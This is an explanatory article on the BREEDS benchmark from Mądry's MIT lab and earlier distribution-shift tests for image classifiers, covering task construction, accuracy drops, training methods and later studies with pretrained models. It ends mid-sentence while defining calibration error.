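# BREEDS and 3DB: two tools from Aleksander Madry's MIT lab for testing image models under distribution shift

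## How image classifiers were tested on unfamiliar images before 2020

BREEDS and 3DB, both from Aleksander Mądry's lab at MIT, test how well computer-vision models, the programs that name or locate things in pictures, handle images unlike those in their training data. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) regroups the categories of a standard photo collection, so that a model trained on some breeds of dog has to label other breeds as dogs. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a joint project with Microsoft Research, presents software that renders 3D scenes in which the user can change an object's pose, surface or background. Researchers already had many tests of this general kind by 2020, and each tool covers something those tests missed.

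An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "school bus". Developers train it on a large set of labelled pictures, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. They then test it by counting its correct answers on pictures they held back from training.

### ImageNet and what its test set measures

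ImageNet was the standard collection for testing image classifiers for most of the 2010s. Its makers took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy (a whippet is a dog, a dog is a mammal), entered them into image search engines in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the concept. The collection had more than 14 million images by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the fixed subset used in the yearly contest, which has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one label from a list of 1,000. The organisers did not release the test labels, so published accuracies mostly refer to the validation images. Dogs appear often in this literature because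 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

A classifier's accuracy on held-out test images estimates its accuracy on all the images that the process behind the dataset could produce. For a test set of 10,000 images, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the sampling error at only about one percentage point either way. But the estimate applies only to images produced by that same process.

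Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that people upload the photographs they want to share, which skews datasets built from those photographs towards typical backgrounds, few rotations and few viewpoints. A network can score higher by relying on these patterns. The held-out images share them, so the test score cannot show how much the network depends on them.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Suppose a supermarket trains a classifier to recognise fruit at the self-service scales, using photographs from one branch, and then installs it in a second branch with yellower lamps and apples in plastic bags. The photographs from the first branch are the source domain and those from the second are the target domain. If the classifier is right on 95 of 100 new photographs from the first branch and on 70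 of 100 from the second, its source accuracy is 95% and its target accuracy is 70%. Neither figure includes photographs from the training set, so the drop is due to the change of branch and not to memorised examples.

### Four ways to build a shifted test

The easiest way to get unfamiliar test images is to corrupt existing ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this to the ImageNet validation set to create ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a model's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. They then averaged the results over all types, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better. ResNet-50,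 a newer and much more accurate network, scored 76.7, mainly because it made fewer errors on all images, corrupted or not. When they subtracted each model's error rate on clean images first, to count only the extra errors caused by corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105. Averaged over the 15 types, corruption therefore increased its error rate about as much as AlexNet's.

Most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on huge collections of images scraped from the web, which already contain many blurred and over-compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that recent models score close to the ceiling on such tests, and that a high score no longer distinguishes a model that generalises from one whose training data included the distortion. They built six stranger distortions and found that the best models now match or beat the best human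 observers on them. Whether a test counts as "shifted" therefore depends as much on the training data as on the test, so an unchanged benchmark can stop measuring what it was built to measure.

Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the whole construction of the ImageNet validation set. Its 10,000 new images came from the same source, the photo site Flickr, and had a similar range of upload dates. Paid annotators received the same instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, though ideally it would not have changed. The top-ranked model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

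The obvious suspect was ten years of tuning models against the same validation images. If that were the cause, the most heavily tuned recent models should have gained least on the new images. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The two accuracies lay close to a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so that each point gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly moved. They concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. On this evidence, held-out accuracy is a good guide to which of two models is better and a poor guide to how often either will be right.

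Part of that drop turned out to come from a statistical bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones. The matching relied on a quality score, which is how often annotators accept an image as showing its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, a study from MIT and Berkeley that included all three BREEDS authors, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured the score and corrected the bias. About 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The team that collected the new images had been careful to keep everything the same, but had unintentionally introduced a difference. Santurkar and colleagues cite this result as a reason for building shifts inside an existing dataset instead of collecting new pictures.

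Barbu and colleagues wanted a large but controlled change in the images, so for ObjectNet they asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the 50,000 that passed checks cover 313 classes. On the 113 classes that also occur in ImageNet, six leading ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet itself. Here too, models that did better on ImageNet also did better on the new images, but the gap stayed large.

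How much of that gap comes from unusual angles and rooms is debatable. *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction* (2020) argues that the original test gave classifiers whole scenes containing several objects, when it should have given them only the part of the picture containing the target object. Barbu and colleagues had described their objects as mostly centred and seldom hidden, with many of the backgrounds not particularly cluttered. These descriptions can both be true of a set of 50,000 household photos. Other objects in the frame probably account for some of the lost accuracy, but the headline figure does not separate out their effect.

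The last kind of test changes the proportions of the same kinds of image. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained normally averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Its average would fall towards the lower figure if waterbirds on land were more common.

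Sagawa and colleagues also tried a remedy called group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss within whichever group currently has the highest. By itself this helped only partly on Waterbirds and not at all on a second task with celebrity faces, because a large network can fit every training image perfectly, and then no group has any loss left to reduce. Combined with stopping the training early, it raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell by a few points. The developer must know the groups in advance and have at least some training images from each, so the method can't help with a kind of bird that is missing from the training set.

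### Studies of one factor at a time

Tests like ObjectNet show that accuracy falls on unfamiliar images, but they are less useful for explaining why. A second line of work tried to isolate single causes, and 3DB later reproduced three of these studies in rendered scenes.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs, then the dominant type of image classifier) recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50,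 a CNN. This texture bias came more from the training data than from the network design. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time, and it also performed better under nearly every image distortion they tried.

For some years it was almost taken for granted that CNNs are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues is a poor way to measure its reliance on either. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the whole figure. The two results conflict less than the papers' titles do, because a network that relies on small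 patches will do badly on an image of a cat with elephant skin whether the contents of those patches are called texture or local shape.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), which the MIT lab released two months before BREEDS, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues studied how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, cut the objects out, and recombined objects and backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered over, classified around 40–50% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They also measured the effect of misleading backgrounds. Networks trained on the full ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when objects were pasted onto a background from any class than when they were pasted onto a random background from the same class.

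People tend to quote this study's figure of 87.5%, which is the share of objects for which Xiao and colleagues could find some background that made a classifier name the background's class. That figure comes from searching many backgrounds for the worst case. The drop of 6 to 14 points is much closer to what a classifier would lose on an ordinary unlucky background. Cutting and pasting also lowered accuracy, with ResNet-50 falling from 96.2% on untouched images to 82.3% on objects pasted onto backgrounds of the right class. An edited photograph is itself a shifted image, so part of any drop measured this way comes from the editing.

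The third factor was pose. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested it by rendering 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, against a plain background. The Inception-v3 classifier labeled 83% of the renders correctly when they showed the objects from customary angles, better than its score on real ImageNet photographs. When the objects were in random positions and rotations, it labeled the median object correctly 3.09% of the time. Sometimes a turn of 8 to 10 degrees was enough to make it mislabel an object it had labeled correctly. Adding misclassified poses to the training data did not help much with other objects of the same class.

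Alcorn and colleagues had self-driving cars in mind, but their figure of three per cent accuracy covers the whole space of possible poses, including ones rarely seen on the road, such as a school bus upside down in mid-air. They drew rotations uniformly from the full circle and distances from a wide range, and the correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera. To estimate an error rate on the road, one would need to know how often each pose occurs there. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a big library of 3D models, reports the same weakness in a much larger set of objects, with accuracy still degrading dramatically at unusual orientations.

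### What was missing

Before Mądry's lab studied unfamiliar images, it worked on a related problem, adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with a change computed to make a classifier fail but too faint for a person to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put adversarial training into its general form. At each step, the method searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss on a training image, then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. This protects against the changes it searches over, but experiments are needed to show whether the protection extends to fog, new backgrounds or new breeds of dog.

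Classifiers had hardly been tested on new breeds. The direct forerunner of BREEDS is Appendix G of the ImageNet-C paper, where Hendrycks and Dietterich spend about a page on what they call subtype robustness. People can tell that an unfamiliar species of bird is still a bird, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know whether classifiers can do the same. They picked 25 broad types by hand, such as bird, footwear and musical instrument. Subtypes among the 1,000 contest classes counted as seen, and those found only in the larger ImageNet collection counted as unseen. They took networks trained on the 1,000 classes, refitted the last layer on the seen subtypes to predict the 25 types, and compared accuracy on seen and unseen subtypes. Every network did noticeably worse on the unseen subtypes, and no design stood out from the general trend.

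The idea was good, but the test was small, with only one task and one hand-made grouping. It also didn't measure how well people do on the same images, so some of the gap could have come from subtypes that are hard for anybody. The extra ImageNet classes later stopped being public, which made the test hard to repeat. In the 2021 conference version of *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, there was still no large-scale vision benchmark for subpopulations absent from training. Nearly every deployed model will encounter this shift, since no training set contains every kind of dog or every kind of weather.

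The other gap was practical. Leclerc and colleagues complain that every study of this kind required its own tools, as well as a lot of expertise and manual labour. Geirhos and colleagues needed style transfer, Xiao and colleagues needed software for cutting out objects, and Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30 after checking the renders against photographs. Most of the studies also varied one thing at a time, and there was no common tool for testing combinations. A classifier might handle a strange angle or a strange background alone and still fail when it gets both together.

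## BREEDS in 2020: testing on subpopulations absent from training

BREEDS turned the one-page experiment by Hendrycks and Dietterich into a procedure that works for any dataset whose classes form a hierarchy. ImageNet's 1,000 labels are more detailed than many tasks need. Someone who only wants to know whether a picture shows a dog can merge all the breeds into one class, and the original labels still give the breed in each picture. Santurkar and colleagues call the merged class a superclass and the original classes inside it subpopulations. Most datasets have no subpopulation labels, and collecting them would be hard work, but here the original class labels already provide them.

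### Building a task

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a depth in the class hierarchy, counted in steps down from the root, "entity". Every category at that depth is a possible superclass. To get a more specialised task, keep only one branch, such as living things.
2. Choose how many subpopulations each superclass should have. Drop the superclasses that have too few, and draw that number at random from each of the others.
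3. Split each superclass's subpopulations at random into two halves. One half goes into the source domain and the other into the target domain. All images are labelled with their superclass only.
4. Train a model on the source domain.
5. Count its correct answers on held-out images from the source domain, then on held-out images from the target domain.

In the LIVING-17 task, for example, "bear" is one of 17 superclasses. The model trains on pictures of sloth bears and American black bears, and is tested on pictures of brown bears and ice bears (polar bears). The correct label for all four is "bear". Both training species are dark, so a network could do well on the source images by associating shaggy black fur with bears. It would then have trouble with polar bears, which it might confuse with the Arctic fox, one of the two training subpopulations for "fox".

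The four tasks in the paper differ in how broad their superclasses are. The number in each name is the number of superclasses.

| Task | Branch of the hierarchy | Depth | Subpopulations per superclass | Example superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | everything | 3 | 20 | mammal, furniture |
| ENTITY-30 | everything | 4 | 8 | carnivore, fruit |
| LIVING-17 | living things | 5 | 4 | bear, ape |
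| NON-LIVING-26 | non-living things | 5 | 4 | fence, ball |

The held-out images are ImageNet's validation images, 50 per class. LIVING-17 has only 34 target subpopulations, so its target accuracy is measured on 1,700 images and has a margin of error of more than two percentage points. ENTITY-13 has 6,500 target images and a margin of a little over one point.

Mądry's lab included the procedure in its software library, robustness, so that others could make their own tasks. *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, the library's guide, explains the settings and the four ready-made tasks. One line of its sample code mistakenly loads the "target" images from the source dataset, so anyone who copies it unchanged will measure source accuracy twice and find no drop.

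### Repairing WordNet

The algorithm needs a hierarchy in which categories at the same depth are about equally broad and their members look alike. ImageNet came with a hierarchy called WordNet, but WordNet sorts the meanings of words, and Santurkar and colleagues found three problems with using it for images. First, some categories are too abstract to group things by appearance. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", though they look nothing alike. Second, the level of detail is uneven, so depth doesn't reliably show how specific a category is. The branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the one under "cat". Third, a category can have several parents, so some images would belong to two superclasses and have two correct answers. When Huh, Agrawal and Efros clustered WordNet automatically in 2016, the groups "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes.

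Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand, using four operations. Collapsing a node removes it and attaches its children directly to its parents, which eliminates needless intermediate levels. Inserting a dummy node above a category moves that category down one level, so that it lines up with others of similar breadth. Deleting a node removes it and all its links, which they did to abstract categories like "covering". Adding an edge gives a new parent to children that a deletion has left without one. They put "dog" on the same level as "cat" and "flower", and removed some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. In the finished hierarchy, every category has exactly one parent.

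Some odd groupings remain in the benchmarks. NON-LIVING-26 has a superclass for squash, the vegetable. In ENTITY-30, "footwear" includes knee pads, and a model that has learned "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples has to recognize corn, acorns and buckeyes as fruit. Failing to call an acorn a fruit counts as an error on the test, but few users would worry about that mistake.

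### Can people do it?

A drop in accuracy means little if the task makes no sense. For example, someone who had seen only window shades and shower curtains would not guess that pyjamas belong in the same group. To check that their superclasses made sense, Santurkar and colleagues gave a version of the task to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They paired every superclass with three others chosen at random. For each pair, workers saw 20 source images from each superclass, without the superclass names, and sorted 12 new images into the two groups. Three workers did each task, for 15 cents each.

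People did only slightly worse when the 12 images came from the target domain than when they came from the source domain. On ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the difference was within the margin of error. People also did better with the repaired superclasses than with the automatic WordNet groups, even on source images, so the repairs seem to have helped.

The researchers gave DenseNet-121, their most accurate network, the same two-way choice by checking which of the two superclasses it rated more probable. It was clearly more accurate than the workers on source images, which isn't surprising, since it had trained on tens of thousands of images and they had looked at 40. It was less accurate than the workers on target images. This result is the important one because it shows that the target images contain enough information to do better than the network did.

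The study is good evidence that the superclasses are coherent, but it is a limited measure of human ability. The workers' scores can't be compared with the full-task accuracies below, because sorting into two groups is much easier than choosing among 17 or 30, and guessing alone gets half the images right. The researchers hid the superclass names to stop people from using what they already knew, but this can only have worked in part. Anyone who sees 20 photographs of sloth bears and black bears will think "bears", and already knows that a polar bear is one. Most target subpopulations were therefore not new to the workers, so the study is weak evidence about how people would cope with an animal they had never seen.

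### How far accuracy fell

Santurkar and colleagues trained six convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, on the source domain of each task. The table shows the results in per cent for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The last column gives its target accuracy after partial retraining.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after last-layer retraining |
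|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 90.9 | 61.5 | 76.7 |
| ENTITY-30 | 87.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| LIVING-17 | 92.0 | 58.2 | 83.4 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 73.5 |

The drop in accuracy ranges from 29 points on ENTITY-13 to 46 points on NON-LIVING-26. This is far more than models lost on the remade ImageNet test set, even though the training and test photographs in BREEDS come from the same collection.

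The tasks differ too much to show that networks handle new animals better than new objects. Narrow superclasses make the shift milder, because the unseen subpopulations are more similar to the seen ones, but they also leave fewer training images per superclass. The number of possible answers also differs between tasks. Within a single task, accuracy on the source subpopulations was fairly even across superclasses, while the drop on unseen subpopulations varied widely. Either some superclasses are broader than others, or networks are more sensitive to the change in some of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

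Across the whole range of networks, those with higher source accuracy usually kept a larger fraction of it on the target domain, as they had on the remade ImageNet test set. But the margins of error for target accuracy overlap among ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on all four tasks, so source accuracy is little help in choosing between nearly equal models.

### What last-layer retraining shows

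The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features. A network might fail on polar bears because its features don't capture what polar bears have in common with other bears, or because the last layer gives the wrong weights to features that capture it well enough.

To find out whether the features or the last layer caused the failure, Santurkar and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on images from the target domain. ResNet-18 recovered about half of its lost accuracy on ENTITY-13 and about three quarters on LIVING-17. So the features it had learned from sloth bears and black bears were useful for polar bears too, and much of the original failure came from how the last layer used them. Networks trained on the target domain from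 the start still did better, so the features could have been improved.

Retraining helps diagnose the problem but doesn't solve it, because it requires labelled pictures of the new subpopulations, which are no longer unseen once the model has trained on them. The retrained figures are also slightly inflated, because Santurkar and colleagues tried 13 learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) and kept whichever gave the best accuracy on the test images.

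They used the same method to study how much the results depend on the split. On ENTITY-13 and ENTITY-30, they compared the random split with an easier and a harder one. In the easier split, the source and target subpopulations are close relatives in the hierarchy, as if "mammal" had some dogs in both the source and the target. In the harder split they are far apart, as if all the dogs were in one of the two. Source accuracy hardly changed. Target accuracy varied drastically and was lowest for the harder split, but after last-layer retraining it was similar for all three. The features seem to generalize better to new subpopulations than the classifier built on them.

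The split therefore has a large effect on overall target accuracy, and a random split can make a particular superclass easier or harder. In ENTITY-30, all four target subpopulations of "carnivore" are dog breeds, as are three of its four training subpopulations. For "ungulate", the training subpopulations are llamas, gazelles, zebras and oxen, and the target subpopulations are hogs, warthogs, hartebeests and hippopotamuses. A target accuracy of 50% is an average over shifts as different as these.

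### Training methods that were supposed to help

Researchers had developed training methods that make networks less sensitive to noise, texture and other changes in an image. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether four of these methods also help with unseen subpopulations. Because such methods often lower source accuracy, the researchers compared them by relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of source images and 60% of target images has a relative accuracy of 0.667.

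Adversarial training gave mixed results. Its strength setting limits how much it can change a training image. For ResNet-50 at a strength of 0.5, relative accuracy on ENTITY-13 rose from 62.48 / 91.54 = 0.683 to 63.01 / 89.87 = 0.701. On LIVING-17 it fell from 58.22 / 92.40 = 0.630 to 55.97 / 90.79 = 0.616. On the other two tasks it rose by less than 0.01.

Relative accuracy can also rise because source accuracy, its denominator, has fallen. Most of the gain on ENTITY-13 comes from a 1.7-point drop in source accuracy, while target accuracy rose by only half a point, well within the margin of error. On ENTITY-30, relative accuracy rose from 0.573 to 0.580 even though target accuracy fell. That model makes more errors on both familiar and unfamiliar images, yet it would rank as more robust by this measure. Relative accuracy is useful for comparing training methods, but anyone choosing a model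 to deploy should look at source and target accuracy separately.

Santurkar and colleagues found adversarial training more promising when they also retrained the last layer. With retraining, adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 87.2% on the LIVING-17 target domain, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training, and its gains across the four tasks ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points. But ResNet-18 lost accuracy on all four, so the benefit may depend on the size of the network.

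Random erasing blanks out a block of the image in about half of the training examples, so the network can't rely on any one part of an object. It did not lower ResNet-18's source accuracy, and it changed target accuracy by between zero and 1.4 points, all within the margins of error. With ResNet-34, results improved slightly on two tasks and got slightly worse on two others.

The other two methods were Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle to the training images, and the stylized training of Geirhos and colleagues, which repaints them so that texture is no longer a reliable clue. Both lowered ResNet-18's source accuracy by 10 to 17 points and reduced its relative accuracy on every task. The failure of stylized training suggests that texture helps identify the kind of thing in a picture, which makes some sense, since polar bears and black bears both have fur. The researchers did not tune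 the settings much, though, and expected that a better-chosen amount of Gaussian noise could match adversarial training.

None of the four methods raised relative accuracy by more than a few percentage points. In the 2021 conference version, Santurkar and colleagues add that the same kinds of methods help much more against corrupted images, and that handling unseen subpopulations may require different ones.

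### Controlled shifts and real ones

The main objection to tests of this kind comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications. For one of them, they trained a network to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from a hospital it had not seen. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%. (They call this "domain generalization" and mostly keep "subpopulation shift" for changes in proportion, so the term has a narrower meaning in their work than in BREEDS.)

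Koh and colleagues accept that the photographs in BREEDS are realistic, but doubt that the split is. They give the example of training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it only at night, when any reasonable developer would have collected both. By the same reasoning, someone building a bear detector would collect pictures of brown bears. They consider datasets like BREEDS important for developing methods but "not sufficient" to ensure that the methods work on real shifts. They also cite evidence that robustness to one kind of shift often fails to carry over to another. Some models cope with corrupted images but not with a change of dataset, and one method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently made results worse on satellite images.

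The advantage of BREEDS is that the experimenter knows what changed. Two wildlife cameras, another example from WILDS, differ in lighting, angle, background, vegetation and how often each species walks past. If accuracy falls from one camera to the other, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible, or whether the second camera's pictures are just harder to classify. Koh and colleagues had to run an extra experiment to test that last possibility for the hospitals. They moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the unfamiliar hospital was a large part of the problem. This check is easy with BREEDS because researchers can train a second network on the target domain and measure its accuracy there.

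This argument is right about how the data were collected but slightly overstated about the images themselves. The list of subpopulations is known exactly, but other features of the images change with it. Adding polar bears also adds white fur and ice, and Xiao and colleagues had just shown how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. BREEDS can show that a network fails on polar bears, but not whether the fur or the ice causes the failure.

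The two groups partly agree. Koh and colleagues say that isolated shifts allow cleaner experiments, and Santurkar and colleagues say that no single benchmark is enough and that robustness to one kind of shift may not extend to others.

To predict accuracy after deployment, one would also need to know how often unseen subpopulations turn up. They make up the whole of a BREEDS target domain, but usually only part of what a deployed model sees. If their share is *p*, and they are about as unfamiliar as the ones in the test, then

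expected accuracy = (1 − *p*) × source accuracy + *p* × target accuracy.

For ResNet-18 on LIVING-17, this gives 88.6% if 10% of images show an unseen subpopulation and 75.1% if half do. BREEDS supplies the two accuracies, but *p* has to be measured where the model will be used.

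## BREEDS from 2021 to 2026: pretraining, new training methods and overconfidence

The networks in the 2020 experiments started from random weights and learned only from the source domain. Developers now usually take a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general collection of images, and adapt it to their own task. This tends to raise accuracy, but it makes a BREEDS score harder to interpret, because the pretraining images may include the subpopulations that the benchmark excludes from training.

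### Adapting a pretrained model

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters. Linear probing fits only the last layer, like the last-layer retraining of 2020, but on source images. Across ten shifted datasets, including LIVING-17 and ENTITY-30, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on source images (85% against 83% on average) but less accurate on target images (59% against 66%).

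To explain this, Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose output is *v* · (*Bx*). Here *x* is the image as a list of numbers, *B* turns it into features, and *v* is the last layer. Each step of fine-tuning changes *B* by a combination of the training images. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to all of those images, *Bu* never changes. The last layer adjusts to the features that do change. On LIVING-17, training on dark bears would alter the features of dark bears and fit the last layer to the altered features. The features of polar bears would change less and no longer suit the last layer.

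The remedy is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune. The last layer then starts nearly right, and the features move 10 to 100 times less. Averaged over the ten datasets, this raised target accuracy by 10 points and source accuracy by one point compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning beat linear probing on the target domain in some cases, when the pretrained features were poorer or the two domains were very similar.

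Three years later, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, used the same two BREEDS tasks to study adaptation with only 4 to 16 labelled images per class. They started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without any adaptation by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a bear", and choosing the closest match. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

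| Model | LIVING-17 source | LIVING-17 target | ENTITY-30 source | ENTITY-30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not adapted | 89.8 | 93.7 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Whole image encoder fine-tuned | 92.7 | 94.0 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| Only the top layers fine-tuned | 92.1 | 94.2 | 82.5 | 76.2 |
| SWAT (fine-tuned with extra web images) | 96.9 | 89.1 | 92.8 | 69.4 |
| VEST (the same idea, with a better stopping rule) | 96.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 72.4 |

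Without adaptation, CLIP does at least as well on the target images as on the source images. Adaptation opens a gap on ENTITY-30, where fine-tuning the image encoder raises source accuracy by nearly 12 points but target accuracy by only about 5. SWAT, an earlier method, raises source accuracy much further but leaves target accuracy below that of unadapted CLIP on both tasks.

Wang and colleagues propose VEST, a method whose stopping rule balances what the model gains on the labelled images against what it loses on a separate set of web images. VEST keeps more target accuracy than SWAT, but fine-tuning only the top layers gives the best target accuracy on both tasks. Someone who expected mostly new subpopulations would choose that simpler method.

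### When the model has already seen the test animals

In both studies, the pretraining images probably included the held-out subpopulations. Kumar and colleagues used pretrained features from CLIP and MoCo-v2, a method that learns from ImageNet photographs without their labels. Since every BREEDS subpopulation is an ImageNet class, MoCo-v2's pretraining images include all the held-out subpopulations.

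Wang and colleagues state that CLIP's pretraining data do not overlap with ImageNet. This can mean at most that the two collections share no photographs, because a collection of captioned web pictures as large as CLIP's is bound to contain polar bears, many with "polar bear" in the caption. Wang and colleagues also reused the extra web images they had retrieved for ImageNet's classes, so some held-out subpopulations may have entered the adaptation data with labels.

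So for unadapted CLIP, "source" and "target" are just two sets of test photographs, and its equal scores on them don't measure how well it handles new kinds of thing. The scores do support the 2020 finding that the target images are not inherently harder.

For an adapted pretrained model, BREEDS measures whether training on some kinds of bear damages what the model had already learned about the others. Developers who adapt pretrained models need to know this. Kumar and colleagues' theory explicitly assumes that pretraining covered both domains, so the score is weak evidence about how a model will handle anything that appeared after the pretraining data was collected, such as a new product. Testing for that requires either training from scratch or choosing test subpopulations known to be missing from the pretraining data.

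### Other training methods

The four training methods that Santurkar and colleagues tried in 2020 brought little improvement. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. The best algorithms helped only with spurious correlation, such as the link between waterbirds and watery backgrounds, and class imbalance, where some classes have far more examples than others. A subpopulation that is absent from training is a different type of shift. LIVING-17 was one of the 12 datasets, but Yang and colleagues converted it to fit their benchmark, so their scores on it are not comparable with those from 2020.

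Changing what the network learns to predict gave a more promising result. An ordinary classifier estimates *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each class *y* given the picture *x*. A generative classifier estimates *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the picture given the class, and picks the class with the largest *p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*). If all classes are equally common, this is the class under which the picture is most probable.

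*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a picture, the researchers add random noise to it and have the network predict that noise once for each class label. They repeat this with many noise samples and choose the class with the smallest average error. If the picture shows a bear, the network should predict the noise more accurately with the label "bear" than with the label "fox".

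The reasoning behind the method is that an ordinary classifier can label its training examples correctly using one convenient clue, such as black fur. Its loss is then close to zero, which leaves little training signal for learning other features. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it also keeps learning from the shape of the head and ears.

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative classifiers on the source domains of LIVING-17 and ENTITY-30. At a given source accuracy, these had higher target accuracy than ordinary classifiers, and the advantage was much larger on ENTITY-30. This advantage is better evidence than a rise in relative accuracy, because a fall in source accuracy can't produce it.

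The comparison is not quite even, though. The ordinary classifiers' accuracies come from the 2020 BREEDS paper, so the generative models were compared with five-year-old networks and training recipes. The study's standard diffusion network is also larger, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million for ResNet-50. Li, Kumar and Pathak found on other datasets that larger ordinary classifiers did little better, so size is probably not the explanation.

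Their diffusion models also worked on compressed images from a pretrained encoder. Replacing that encoder with a simple one fitted to each dataset raised target accuracy on tissue slides from 90.8% to 93.8%, but lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. Nobody has reported this check for BREEDS, whose photographs have more in common with Waterbirds than with tissue slides. They also say the method currently takes too much computation to be practical. With 100 noise samples per class, the minimum they used on the other image datasets, classifying one picture in a 30-class task would take 3,000 passes through the network.

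### Confidence on unseen subpopulations

A model that fails on new subpopulations is less dangerous if its confidence also falls, because a person can then check the doubtful cases. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested whether confidence does fall. They trained five kinds of network from scratch, which avoids the overlap problem, and measured both calibration and accuracy.

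A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If it is well calibrated, it is right on about 80% of the pictures where its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Su and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 equal ranges of confidence, called bins, and computed

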